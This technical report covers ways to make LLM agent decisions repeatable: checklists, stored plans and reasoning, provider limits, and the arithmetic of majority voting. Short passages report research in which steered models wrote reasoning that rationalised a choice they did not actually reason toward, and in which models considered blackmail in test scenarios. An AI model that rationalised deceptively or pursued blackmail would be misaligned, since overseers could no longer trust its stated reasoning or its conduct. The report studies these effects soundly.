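Much of this improvement comes from the way Dhage measured it. In the first two conditions, the record included the model's plan in its own words, so "load_document" and "Load Document" counted as different. With the checked plan, the software recorded a standard version instead. The tools, steps and outputs of successful runs were already nearly identical without constraints, and at least 97% of runs succeeded in every condition. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about decisions where an agent's actual choice varies between runs. Runs with the full set of constraints used 15–17% fewer tokens than runs with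 none, but Gemma took 41–47% longer, probably because it often had to resubmit its plan.

*Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) went further and put the whole procedure into program code, which calls the model only for limited subtasks. On a trip-planning test, 35.6% of the system's plans met all the requirements, compared with 18.0% for the best earlier system using the same model. The test measured accuracy, not consistency, but the result shows that a fixed procedure need not make an agent less capable.

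### How repeatable checklist answers are

More evidence on checklists comes from language models that grade other models' work. *SWE Atlas* (2026), *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) and *FinResearchBench II* (2026) all had a model judge the same checklist items several times. So did *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, in a small check of a language model called Luna.

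| Source | Work graded | Runs | Items with the same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE Atlas* | Answers about software | 5 | 99.2% |
| *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, items by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Code changes | 5 | 98% |
| *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, items by Qwen3-32B | Code changes | 5 | 91% |
| *FinResearchBench II* | Financial reports | 3 | 91% |
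| *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* | Written answers | 2 | 86.6% |

For comparison, two models in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) chose the better of two responses, and about 14% of their verdicts changed on a repeat. The tasks and models differ too much to credit the checklists with the whole gap. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) compares grading with and without checklists on the same task, scoring answers to open biomedical questions. The correlation between different models' scores was 0.35 when they graded on a few abstract qualities and 0.82 when they used a fixed checklist for each question. This measures agreement between models, not between repeated runs of one model, but both depend on how much the instructions leave to interpretation.

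The wording of the items affects how consistently the judge answers them. With the same judge, items written by the weaker model, Qwen3-32B, were more than four times as likely to get inconsistent answers as those written by Claude. Factual questions are probably safest. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered 44 questions about a scientific paper eight times. Repeated answers had an average similarity of 0.92 for factual questions and 0.55 for questions asking for a justification, partly because longer answers leave more room for different wording. A refund checklist should therefore ask "Did the customer buy the item in the last 30 days?" before "Is the customer's explanation convincing?"

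A long checklist can lose some of this advantage. If two runs independently have a 0.98 probability of agreeing on each of ten items, they agree on all ten only 82% of the time. The verdict may still be the same when an item differs. If a single "no" is enough to deny the refund, one changed answer reverses the verdict only when all the other answers are "yes".

Fixed questions may also help when a request is reworded, a problem that a deterministic server does not address. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models Through Chain of Guidance* reports that a model answers differently worded versions of a question more consistently when a fixed series of prompts guides it. A checklist could work similarly, by reducing two descriptions of the same purchase to the same set of facts.

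### When the criteria are wrong

A checklist can lead a model to make the same wrong decision consistently. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, had models grade security reports against different checklists. A report passed only if it met every item. Models using checklists written by a person passed 96–98% of the correct reports. With model-written checklists, they passed only 2–8%, mostly because those checklists included requirements that weren't in the task. Switching between three Claude models as graders changed these rates by only a few percentage points.

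When a case must pass every item, small error rates add up. If each of ten items wrongly fails 5% of good cases, independently, only about 60% of good cases pass all ten. In one test, Asgari and colleagues let reports pass with a single "no", and the share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to 69.4%.

Asking a model to improve the checklist through repeated self-review cut the share of correct reports that passed from 97% to 6%. A company should therefore test every revision on past cases with known outcomes. It should count wrongly denied and wrongly approved requests separately, because a checklist that denies everything will look accurate if nearly all the test cases deserve denial.

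The choice of precedents matters for the same reason. In the test of worked examples described earlier, changing only the examples moved scores by up to 12 points. Using the same precedents on every run removes that source of variation, but they may not be the best ones.

### Early errors

When a decision depends on earlier text, mistakes in that text can carry over into the decision. The Mia Sara answer is one case, and *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) gives another from multiple-choice questions about images. The correct option was slightly ahead before the model began to reason, but a quarter of the way through the reasoning, a wrong option had taken the lead, which it kept to the end.

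Models sometimes recover from mistakes in their reasoning. In tests by Iwase and colleagues, a model that rewrote the last quarter of its reasoning was less likely to repeat a wrong answer than a right one. Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences in which the model reconsidered an earlier step were among the most influential. A stored chain removes these chances to recover. An engineer can limit the risk by storing only the steps and having the agent look up the facts on each run.

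### Does the written reasoning drive the decision?

If the model has already made its choice before it reasons, fixing the reasoning may achieve little. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal state of two small reasoning models. Before the models had written any reasoning, the classifier predicted whether they would call a tool, with a score above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then altered that state to push the models toward the opposite choice. At the strongest setting, 11–79% of decisions changed, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice. For example, one model normally declined a request to play a song because it had no tool for playing music. With its internal state altered, it argued for setting the volume to 100 instead.

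The verdict can also contradict the reasoning. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) put models under pressure to abandon correct answers. In about half the cases where Qwen3-32B first gave in, its written reasoning still supported the correct answer. The share was 32% on school mathematics, where the answer is the last line of the calculation.

Other evidence shows that the written reasoning does affect the answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), models that were stopped early in their reasoning usually could not give the right answer, and accuracy rose as they wrote more steps. Scalena and colleagues changed many answers by altering numbers early in the chain. These experiments used problems that need several steps, whereas the choice of whether to call a tool may need none. Written reasoning probably has the most influence on decisions that the model can't make without intermediate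 steps.

Stored reasoning can carry a hidden bias into the verdicts of later runs, and a person who reviews it may find nothing wrong. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, and selected chains that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then pasted parts of these chains into prompts that contained no hint. The more of a chain they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. A stored conclusion is also risky. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, models that read a finished chain relied mainly on its stated answer and did not work through the steps again.

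The surest way to make a verdict follow from the criteria is to have the model fill in the checklist and ordinary code apply the rule. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), which tests systems that advise students, points out that such a rule always returns the same action for the same inputs. Its rule-based systems were 90–98% accurate. If a language model supplies the inputs, though, its answers to the checklist can still vary.

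### New information

A fixed plan may also leave out something important about a particular case. For routine work, the loss seems small if the agent can adapt the plan. *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) extracts templates from completed runs and adjusts them to similar new tasks. On five kinds of agent work, this cut costs by 50% on average and kept 96.6% of the accuracy of the best method tested. But average accuracy can stay high even if the agent fails on unusual cases, where a fixed plan is most likely to go wrong.

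Ending a checklist with an open question can help catch problems its author did not anticipate. Some of the reports in Asgari and colleagues' tests omitted a real security weakness that the checklist's author had not known about. One checklist included an item on whether the report mentioned every other real weakness, and it caught all of these omissions. After models reviewed the checklist and deleted that item as vague, it caught only 8–25% of them. The refund checklist could end with a question about whether the message contains anything relevant that the other questions miss. If it does, the case would go to a person. This makes the agent slightly less predictable, because answers to open questions are more likely to vary.

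### What providers still allow

The most literal way to fix a model's reasoning is to write it in advance. With a *prefilled reply*, the developer writes the opening of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Google has ended this option starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which return an error if a request ends with text in the model's role. All later Gemini models will also return an error.

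Developers also have less control over how much a model reasons. Thinking is always on in Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic does not let developers set a fixed token budget for it. A checklist in the prompt therefore guides the model's free reasoning but does not replace it, so the chains still vary somewhat.

Developers also cannot freely reuse that reasoning. Opus 5.5 returns it in blocks tied to one model and one conversation. The API checks whether the instructions, tools or earlier messages have changed since the model produced a block. If a conversation moves to a model that cannot read the blocks, the API drops them without returning an error, so an agent can lose its earlier reasoning with no warning. Opus 5.5 may also decline requests that push it to copy its internal reasoning into the answer.

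A company can still put a checklist, precedents or a stored plan in the instructions as ordinary text. With an open-weight model, whoever runs the software can also write the start of the model's reasoning, because they control all the text it reads. But inserting sentences there may not work well. In scenarios where a model was considering blackmail, Macar and colleagues added handwritten sentences to its reasoning to discourage the blackmail. These had little effect on average, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated itself worked much better.

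## Majority voting: the procedure and its arithmetic

In majority voting, the software asks the model for several answers to the same input and returns the most frequent one. Because this doesn't require making each answer less random, it works on hosted models that no longer accept a temperature setting. Voting almost always makes results more consistent, but it makes them more accurate only when the model's most frequent answer is right, and less accurate otherwise.

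### How the vote works

For the refund agent, the procedure has four steps:

1. The software sends the same request to the model n times, for example five. Each sample has its own chain of thought, and the model does not see the other samples.
2. The software extracts the verdict from each sample and ignores the reasoning.
3. It normalizes the verdicts, so that "Approved." and "approve" count as the same answer.
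4. It counts them and returns the most frequent one.

Researchers call this *self-consistency* when each sample includes a chain of thought. Five samples cost about five times as much as one.

Majority voting needs samples that can differ. A deterministic server would return the same answer five times under greedy decoding, or if every request used the same seed. Each sample should only propose a verdict, and the software should carry out the winning one once, after the count, because the agent might issue five refunds if every sample could act.

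An odd number of votes prevents ties when there are two possible verdicts but not when there are three, since five votes can split 2–2–1. A company could send tied cases to a person. Liu (2026) proves in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* that, with two possible verdicts and ties broken at random, an even number of votes is exactly as accurate as the odd number below it. Under those conditions, adding a fourth vote to three increases the cost without improving accuracy.

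### The original experiments

Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They reasoned that several valid lines of reasoning often lead to the one right answer to a hard problem, while mistaken lines tend to end in different wrong answers. One of their examples asks how far apart two stops are on a 60-mile bike trip, if the first is after 20 miles and the second is 15 miles before the end. Under greedy decoding, PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled chains of thought reached the correct answer, 25, by different routes.

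The researchers tested four families of language models on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. They drew 40 samples per problem at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, took the most frequent answer, and averaged the results over ten repetitions. They compared this with a single chain of thought under greedy decoding.

| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, vote | StrategyQA, greedy | StrategyQA, vote |
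|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1% | 7.3% | 53.3% | 54.9% |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1% | 27.7% | 65.4% | 67.8% |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% | 73.4% | 79.8% |

Voting improved accuracy on almost every combination of model and task. The gains were smaller on StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions than on GSM8K's mathematics problems. One likely reason is that a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the wrong votes all go to the same answer instead of being split among several.

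Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to samples to which the model assigned higher probabilities. The best weighted version scored 74.1% with PaLM on GSM8K, no better than the plain count, because the model gave similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions. They found that accuracy was higher on problems where more of the samples agreed, so they proposed using agreement as a measure of confidence.

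These models are obsolete, and current ones solve most GSM8K problems on the first attempt, so the large gains of 2022 are a poor guide to how much voting helps today.

### Matching answers written in free text

A vote needs a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. Wang and colleagues took the first number after the words "The answer is" and compared the results exactly. Without careful normalization, "25", "25 miles" and "25.0" would count as three different answers and split the vote. An output schema with a few permitted verdicts almost removes this problem.

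Exact matching fails for longer answers, such as an explanation or a computer program, because two samples can mean the same thing in different words. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, compare three ways around this:

- **Universal Self-Consistency** puts all the answers into a new prompt and has the language model choose the most consistent one.
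- **Weighted Unigram Consistency Score** measures how many words the answers share, with weights based on the model's probabilities.
- **Latent Self-Consistency**, their own method, turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picks the answer whose vector is most similar to the others.

To get the vectors, Latent Self-Consistency adds six special tokens to the end of each answer and reads the model's internal state at those tokens. Oh and Lee trained only these tokens, so that answers with the same conclusion would have similar vectors. If Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between answers i and j, the score of answer i among N answers is

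wᵢ = (1 ÷ (N − 1)) × Σⱼ exp(Sᵢⱼ / 0.5)

where the sum covers all the other answers. The exponential gives extra weight to close matches. Raising a similarity from 0.8 to 0.9 adds about four times as much to the score as raising one from 0.1 to 0.2. An answer in a tight group therefore beats one that vaguely resembles everything.

The researchers drew ten answers per question from three open-weight models. On short-answer tests, Latent Self-Consistency was about as accurate as exact matching. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, they averaged 72.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.3% for a single answer. On long answers, Latent Self-Consistency chose an answer from the largest group 92.4% of the time, compared with about 80% for each of the other two methods. GPT-4.1 determined which group was largest, so these figures depend on its judgment. Latent Self-Consistency added at most 0.9% to the running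 time, while Universal Self-Consistency added 7–18%.

Latent Self-Consistency needs access to the model's internal state, which companies using a hosted model do not have. For most decisions, they can do without it by putting the verdict in its own field and voting only on that field. They still have to choose which explanation to give the customer. Five samples can all contain a denial but give different reasons for it, so the explanation should at least come from a sample with the winning verdict.

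### Condorcet's theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet studied juries that choose between two verdicts, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern form of his theorem. If jurors vote independently and each has the same probability of being right, greater than 1/2, then the majority of a larger odd-numbered jury is more likely to be right, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the jury grows. If each juror is right less than half the time, a larger jury is more likely to be wrong.

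For n votes, where n is odd and each is right with probability p, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where k is the number of correct votes and the sum runs from k = (n + 1)/2 to n. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n votes are correct. With five votes and p = 0.7, the terms are:

- **Three correct votes:** 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
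- **Four correct votes:** 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- **Five correct votes:** 0.7⁵ = 0.168

They add up to 0.84. The same calculation for other values of p shows how voting affects accuracy and consistency:

| Accuracy of one sample | Accuracy of five votes | Two samples agree | Two five-vote results agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
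| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

Voting raises agreement from 0.58 to 0.73 whether the model is right 70% or 30% of the time. It removes nearly half of the errors when the model is right 70% of the time, and nearly half of the correct answers when it is right 30% of the time.

When the leading verdicts are close, voting takes many samples to make decisions consistent. For the refund request with probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, two single samples agree 43.5% of the time. With five votes and ties broken at random, approval wins about 66% of the time, and two voted results agree only 53% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement would take roughly 60 votes per decision.

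### When there are more than two answers

With more than two possible answers, majority voting is really *plurality* voting, in which the answer with the most votes wins, even if it gets less than half of them. An answer with a strict majority also wins a plurality vote, so the right answer wins a plurality at least as often as it wins a strict majority, as *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) points out.

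Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability 0.4. If there is only one wrong answer, five votes lower accuracy to 0.32. If there are three wrong answers with a probability of 0.2 each, five votes raise accuracy to about 0.51, and with many votes it approaches 1. Voting helps in the second case because the errors are divided among three answers, which leaves the right answer as the most likely one.

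Voting loses its benefit if one wrong answer is more common than the right one. With probabilities of 0.40 for the right answer, 0.45 for one wrong answer and 0.15 for another, a vote over many samples almost always returns the more common wrong answer. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) states the general rule that the vote converges on the model's most likely answer as the number of samples grows.

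Wrong votes on a mathematics problem can be split among many different answers, so the correct answer may win even with an accuracy of 0.4. A refund agent that can only approve or deny needs an accuracy above 0.5 on a given request for the correct decision to win. Results on mathematics benchmarks can therefore make voting look more useful than it is for such decisions.

### Why voting can lower average accuracy

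Condorcet's theorem assumes that p is the same throughout, but a model's accuracy varies from case to case. Suppose the refund agent chooses between two verdicts and is right 70% of the time on average. On 60% of requests, the easy ones, it is right with probability 0.95. On the other 40%, its probability of being right is only 0.325, perhaps because it misunderstands part of the policy:

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.325 = 0.57 + 0.13 = 0.70

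| Votes | Accuracy on easy requests | Accuracy on hard requests | Overall accuracy | Two results agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 32.5% | 70.0% | 0.77 |
| 3 | 99.3% | 24.8% | 69.5% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 19.8% | 67.8% | 0.87 |
| 21 | 100.0% | 4.7% | 61.9% | 0.96 |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 60% | 1 |

If every request had p = 0.7, five votes would raise accuracy to 84%. Here they lower it to 67.8%, even though the average accuracy of one sample is the same. The easy requests have only five points to gain, while the hard ones have 32.5 points to lose. With a very large number of votes, accuracy approaches the share of requests on which the model is right more than half the time, which is 60%. (Any request at exactly 0.5 would count as half.)

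The five samples are independent given the case, even though they come from one model with the same blind spots. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) explains that repeated samples from a fixed model, with the same prompt and settings, satisfy the binomial formula exactly for each item. Their errors look correlated only across a mixture of cases. In the example, a second sample is wrong 30% of the time overall but 61% of the time when the first was wrong, because a wrong first answer suggests that the request is hard. The harm comes entirely from requests that the model usually gets wrong, and more samples from the same model cannot fix them. When the votes come from different models, the result also depends on how often those models make the same mistakes.

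Adding votes can also raise accuracy at first and then lower it. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) derives the conditions for this when requests have two levels of difficulty. Suppose 60% of requests have p = 0.85 and 40% have p = 0.45. Accuracy rises from 69% with one sample to about 75% with seven, because accuracy on the easy requests improves quickly. It then declines toward 60% as accuracy on the hard requests slowly falls, and is still about 66% with 101 votes. A test with only five or seven samples would not show this decline.

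Real data show the same split between cases. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), gpt-oss-120b checked the work of coding agents against lists of criteria, nine times per criterion. On 19.8% of the criteria, it was wrong more often than right. Its accuracy on these was 10.5% with one vote, 4.4% with five and zero with nine. The zero was guaranteed, because the researchers selected these criteria using the same nine answers. The 10.5% is more informative, because it means that the model's individual answers on these criteria were wrong about 90% of the time.

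Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, compared majority voting to single samples on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Two small models answered each question at least 64 times.

| Model | Accuracy, one sample | Accuracy, 64 votes | Questions on which voting lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | 65.7% |

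Voting lowered accuracy on most questions, but average accuracy still rose because some gains were very large, up to 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama. The count of questions with lower accuracy includes even tiny losses, and the test was very hard for both models. A stronger model would probably have fewer questions on which its most common answer is wrong.

### Predicting the effect from two samples

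A company can estimate whether voting will help before it pays for a large test. Liu shows that two samples per case are enough for a first check if the company knows the correct verdicts. Whatever the mixture of easy and hard cases, three votes are certain to beat one on average if pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong answers.

If every request has p = 0.7, 42% of pairs have one right answer and 9% have none, so the test guarantees an improvement. In the mixed example, the figures are 23% and 18%, so the test doesn't guarantee one. From these shares, Liu's formulas put the accuracy of three votes between 67.4% and 77.8%, a range that includes the true value of 69.5%. The range is much wider for large votes, whose accuracy could approach anything from 47% to 93%. These ranges assume the company knows the shares exactly, and would be wider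 if it estimated them from a small set of test cases.

### How much a vote margin reveals

Once the votes are in, the company also knows how close the result was. With two possible verdicts and the same p for every case, the probability that the majority is right is

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵈ)

where d is the margin, the number of votes for the winner minus the number for the loser. At p = 0.7, a 3–2 vote has a margin of 1 and is right 70% of the time, exactly as often as one sample. A 4–1 vote is right 93% of the time and a 5–0 vote 99%.

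The formula uses the margin between the two sides rather than the total number of votes, because each pair of opposing votes cancels out. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004) compares a 12–0 vote with a 507–493 vote. Under these assumptions, the nearly even second vote is slightly stronger evidence, because its margin is 14 rather than 12.

The formula assumes that the two verdicts were equally likely to be correct before the vote. List derives a more general version for a verdict whose prior probability of being correct is r:

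r ÷ (r + (1 − r) × ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵈ)

Suppose only 10% of refund requests deserve denial, and the agent votes correctly with probability p = 0.7, whichever verdict is correct. A 4–1 vote to deny is right only 59% of the time, and a 3–2 vote to deny only 21%. A company that rarely has good reason to deny refunds should therefore require a larger margin for denials than for approvals. If p depends on which verdict is correct, the total number of votes matters as well as the margin.

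Assuming that p is the same for every case can cause even larger errors. For the earlier mixture of easy and hard requests, the table compares the true probability with the result of the simple formula, using their average accuracy of 0.7 as p.

| Vote | Majority is right, by the formula | Majority is right, in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 99% | 89% |
| 4–1 | 93% | 50% |
| 3–2 | 70% | 37% |

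Easy requests almost never produce a 3–2 vote, so a close result usually means the request is hard and the majority is probably wrong. Even a unanimous vote is wrong 11% of the time. In Bahuguna's results, the most frequent answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama, even on the questions where samples agreed most. A company should therefore measure how often the majority is right at each vote margin on its own past cases instead of relying on the formula.

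A few dissenting samples in a large vote are no reason to reject the result. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that with 20 votes and p = 0.9, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, even though at least two votes go to each side in about 61% of cases.

### A test on four frontier models

In January 2026, Deep Mehta tested voting on newer models in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* Each model answered 100 GSM8K problems with 1, 5 and 20 samples at a temperature of 0.7. Mehta also measured *faithfulness*, or whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. For each sample, the model answered the same problem again without reasoning. The sample scored 1 if the two answers differed, which suggests the reasoning mattered, and 0 if they matched.

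| Model | Accuracy, 1 sample | 5 samples | 20 samples | Faithfulness, 1 sample | 5 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 90% | 86% | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 74.3% | 74.3% | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% | 99% | 98% | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 86% | 83% | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Of the eight comparisons, only GPT-5.2's gain in accuracy with five samples was statistically significant (p = 0.031), and one result at that level among eight could easily arise by chance. Claude's loss in accuracy was well within random variation (p = 0.58), so the study is weak evidence that voting harms that model.

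The model writes each sample without seeing the others, so the average faithfulness of a sample should not depend on how many samples there are. For the same reason, the procedure does not fit Deep Mehta's suggestion that Claude "overthinks" and second-guesses correct answers when it has to produce several chains of thought. Claude's rise from 0.27 to 0.89, followed by a fall to 0.66, more likely comes from a measurement problem, such as failed requests or misread answers.

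The score is also a poor measure of reasoning quality. A model that can solve an easy problem without written reasoning scores 0 even if the reasoning it writes is flawless, and a model whose reasoning changes a right answer to a wrong one scores 1.

Misread answers may have affected accuracy too. GPT-5.2's 78% is surprisingly low for GSM8K, on which the open-weight Qwen3-30B-A3B scored about 94% in the server tests described earlier. The software cut off responses at 1,024 tokens and, if it found no clearly marked answer, took the last number in the response. Part of GPT-5.2's gain from voting could therefore come from correcting misread answers rather than mistakes in reasoning.

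In one of the study's examples, the two are hard to separate. Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes, so the correct answer is $10. Five samples gave 10, 12, 12, 12 and 10, so the vote returned 12. The study attributes the error to rounding, but $12 is also the hourly rate in the question, which the software might have picked up by mistake. Anyone who tests voting should read some raw responses before drawing conclusions from the counts.

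## Diversity in the vote: temperature, number of samples and mixed models

Majority voting only helps if the samples differ, but the more random they are, the less accurate each one tends to be. Engineers therefore look for a level of variety at which voting adds more accuracy than the individual samples lose. They can vary the temperature, the prompt, the input or the model. With recent models, the gain from voting is often small and comes mostly from the first few samples. Mixing models helps less than one would expect from the number of models, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

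### The best temperature for a vote

High temperatures are especially harmful to long answers. Suppose a chain of thought has 500 tokens, and at T = 1 each token has a 0.05% chance of being a slip that ruins the reasoning. The chain then has a 78% chance of containing no slips. If the only choice at each step is between one good token and one slip, the temperature formula raises that chance to 96% at T = 0.8 and lowers it to 41% at T = 1.2.

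In *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off on mathematics problems with open-weight models. As the temperature rose, single samples became less accurate, but votes over many samples became more accurate, often up to a temperature near 1.0. Votes over few samples were most accurate at lower temperatures. A higher temperature spreads out the answers, so a vote needs more samples to find the most common one.

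The researchers also tried adjusting the temperature during the vote. After five samples, the software lowered it if the two leading answers were close and raised it if they were far apart. For Qwen2.5-7B with 40 samples on the harder problems, this raised accuracy from 51.8% to 53.2% on average across starting temperatures, but only from 54.9% to 55.1% at the best starting temperature. The method therefore helps mainly when the starting temperature is poorly chosen.

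In *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, Du, Yang and Welleck (2025) recommend temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7 for general-purpose models and 0.9 to 1.1 for models with extra training on the task. Accuracy changed little near the best temperature, and the best range moved only slowly as the number of samples rose above 32. Both studies used older models. Many new hosted models accept only the default temperature, so an engineer using them can choose only the number of samples.

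### Where more samples stop helping

Frohn (2026), in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, tested voting at Khan Academy, an education non-profit. Four models marked 900 conversations in which high-school students explained their mathematics. Each verdict was a yes or no on one criterion, and the majority verdict of three human raters counted as correct. The table shows Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the human verdicts (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). All the models used their lowest reasoning setting.

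| Model | One call, T = 0 | One call, T = 1 | Three votes | Five votes | Seven votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.564 | 0.750 | 0.757 | 0.761 | 0.761 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.668 | 0.756 | 0.772 | 0.766 | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.708 | 0.701 | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.714 | 0.713 | 0.717 | 0.717 | 0.720 |

Extra votes made no significant difference. Repeated calls to the same model already agreed closely, with a kappa between 0.89 and 0.97, so most of the remaining errors were systematic.

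The two smaller models did much worse at temperature zero. Temperature is unlikely to be the only cause for Nano, whose calls at T = 1 nearly always agreed with one another. If it were, greedy decoding would have had to return a rare verdict on many conversations. Some other difference between the two sets of calls may have contributed.

Voting can improve accuracy more on harder questions. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) tested five open-weight models on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Their average accuracy was 64.1% with three votes, 66.9% with six and 67.2% with nine. The accuracy of one model, gpt-oss-20b, fell from 59.6% to 57.0% with more votes.

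Extra samples add little on easier tests. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 98% of a set of mathematics problems with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. On the same set, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy peaked at about ten samples and declined slightly beyond 15. Loo attributes the decline to noise from the extra samples. But a second model chose each final answer in place of a vote count, and the test had only 250 questions, so the decline could also come from that model or from chance.

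### Stopping early

The software can stop sampling before every vote is in. In *EMS (2026)*, it first collects just over half the votes, then stops as soon as the runner-up can no longer catch up. In a nine-vote count, it would draw five samples and stop if they all agreed. This always gives the same verdict as the full vote, but it skips fewer than half of the samples.

A riskier rule stops the vote when one verdict leads by a fixed margin, such as three votes. The table compares the rules on two refund requests, each with two possible verdicts. The agent approves the clear request with probability 0.9 and the close one with probability 0.55.

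| Rule | Average samples, clear request | Returns the less likely verdict | Average samples, close request | Returns the less likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always nine votes | 9 | 0.09% | 9 | 38% |
| Stop when the nine-vote result is certain | 5.6 | 0.09% | 7.5 | 38% |
| Stop at a lead of three | 3.7 | 0.14% | 8.8 | 35% |

On the clear request, the lead-of-three rule uses 58% fewer samples than a nine-sample vote and almost always returns the same verdict. On the close request, it uses almost as many samples as the nine-sample vote. If 80% of requests are clear and the rest are close, the rule uses 4.7 samples on average. In practice, it also needs a cap on the number of samples, since a close vote can go on for a long time.

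*Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes another rule, which stops sampling when the last few answers are all the same. *BARS* (2026) tests it with windows of two, three and four answers. A window of two is risky, because the first two samples on the close request are both denials 20% of the time. Other methods share one sampling budget among many requests and give the next sample to the request whose result is least certain.

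Stopping rules with a formal guarantee take much longer to stop. One in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) ensures with 95% confidence that the leading answer is the model's most probable one. It needs at least 53 samples, even if they are all identical, so it doesn't save any samples when the budget is 20.

Cutting the number of samples from five to two reduces the cost by a factor of 2.5 at most. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) therefore recommends deciding beforehand which requests need a vote. Early stopping also doesn't correct systematic errors. It stops soonest when the samples agree, even if they agree on the wrong verdict.

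### Varying the prompt

Rewording a request before each vote can make decisions fairer between customers. In the earlier example of two customers who described the same facts differently, separate large votes on their messages would approve one and deny the other. If the software collects half the votes on each wording, the average probabilities are 0.485 for approval, 0.415 for denial and 0.10 for escalation, and a large vote approves both. This works only if the software produces similar rewordings from either message, and a model that rewrites a complaint may keep the emphasis that caused the difference.

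Developers can also prompt the model to use different methods. In *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026), a model solves a problem once in prose and once by writing a program, and sampling can stop if the two answers match. An arithmetic error is unlikely to affect both answers, but a misreading of the question could. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) mixes temperatures instead, voting at each temperature and then among the winners.

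### What correlated votes are worth

The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent votes that would be as informative as a set of correlated ones. Suppose every vote has variance σ² and every pair of votes has correlation r. The average of n votes then has variance

(σ² ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of m independent votes has variance σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

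Nine votes with a correlation of r = 0.44 are worth 9 ÷ 4.52, or about two independent votes. As the number of votes n grows, the effective number m approaches 1/r, so at this correlation it never exceeds 2.3.

Repeated samples from one model can be just as correlated across a mixture of cases. In the earlier mixture of easy and hard refund requests, r is about 0.45, so nine samples are also worth about two independent votes. People mix models in the hope that their errors will be less alike.

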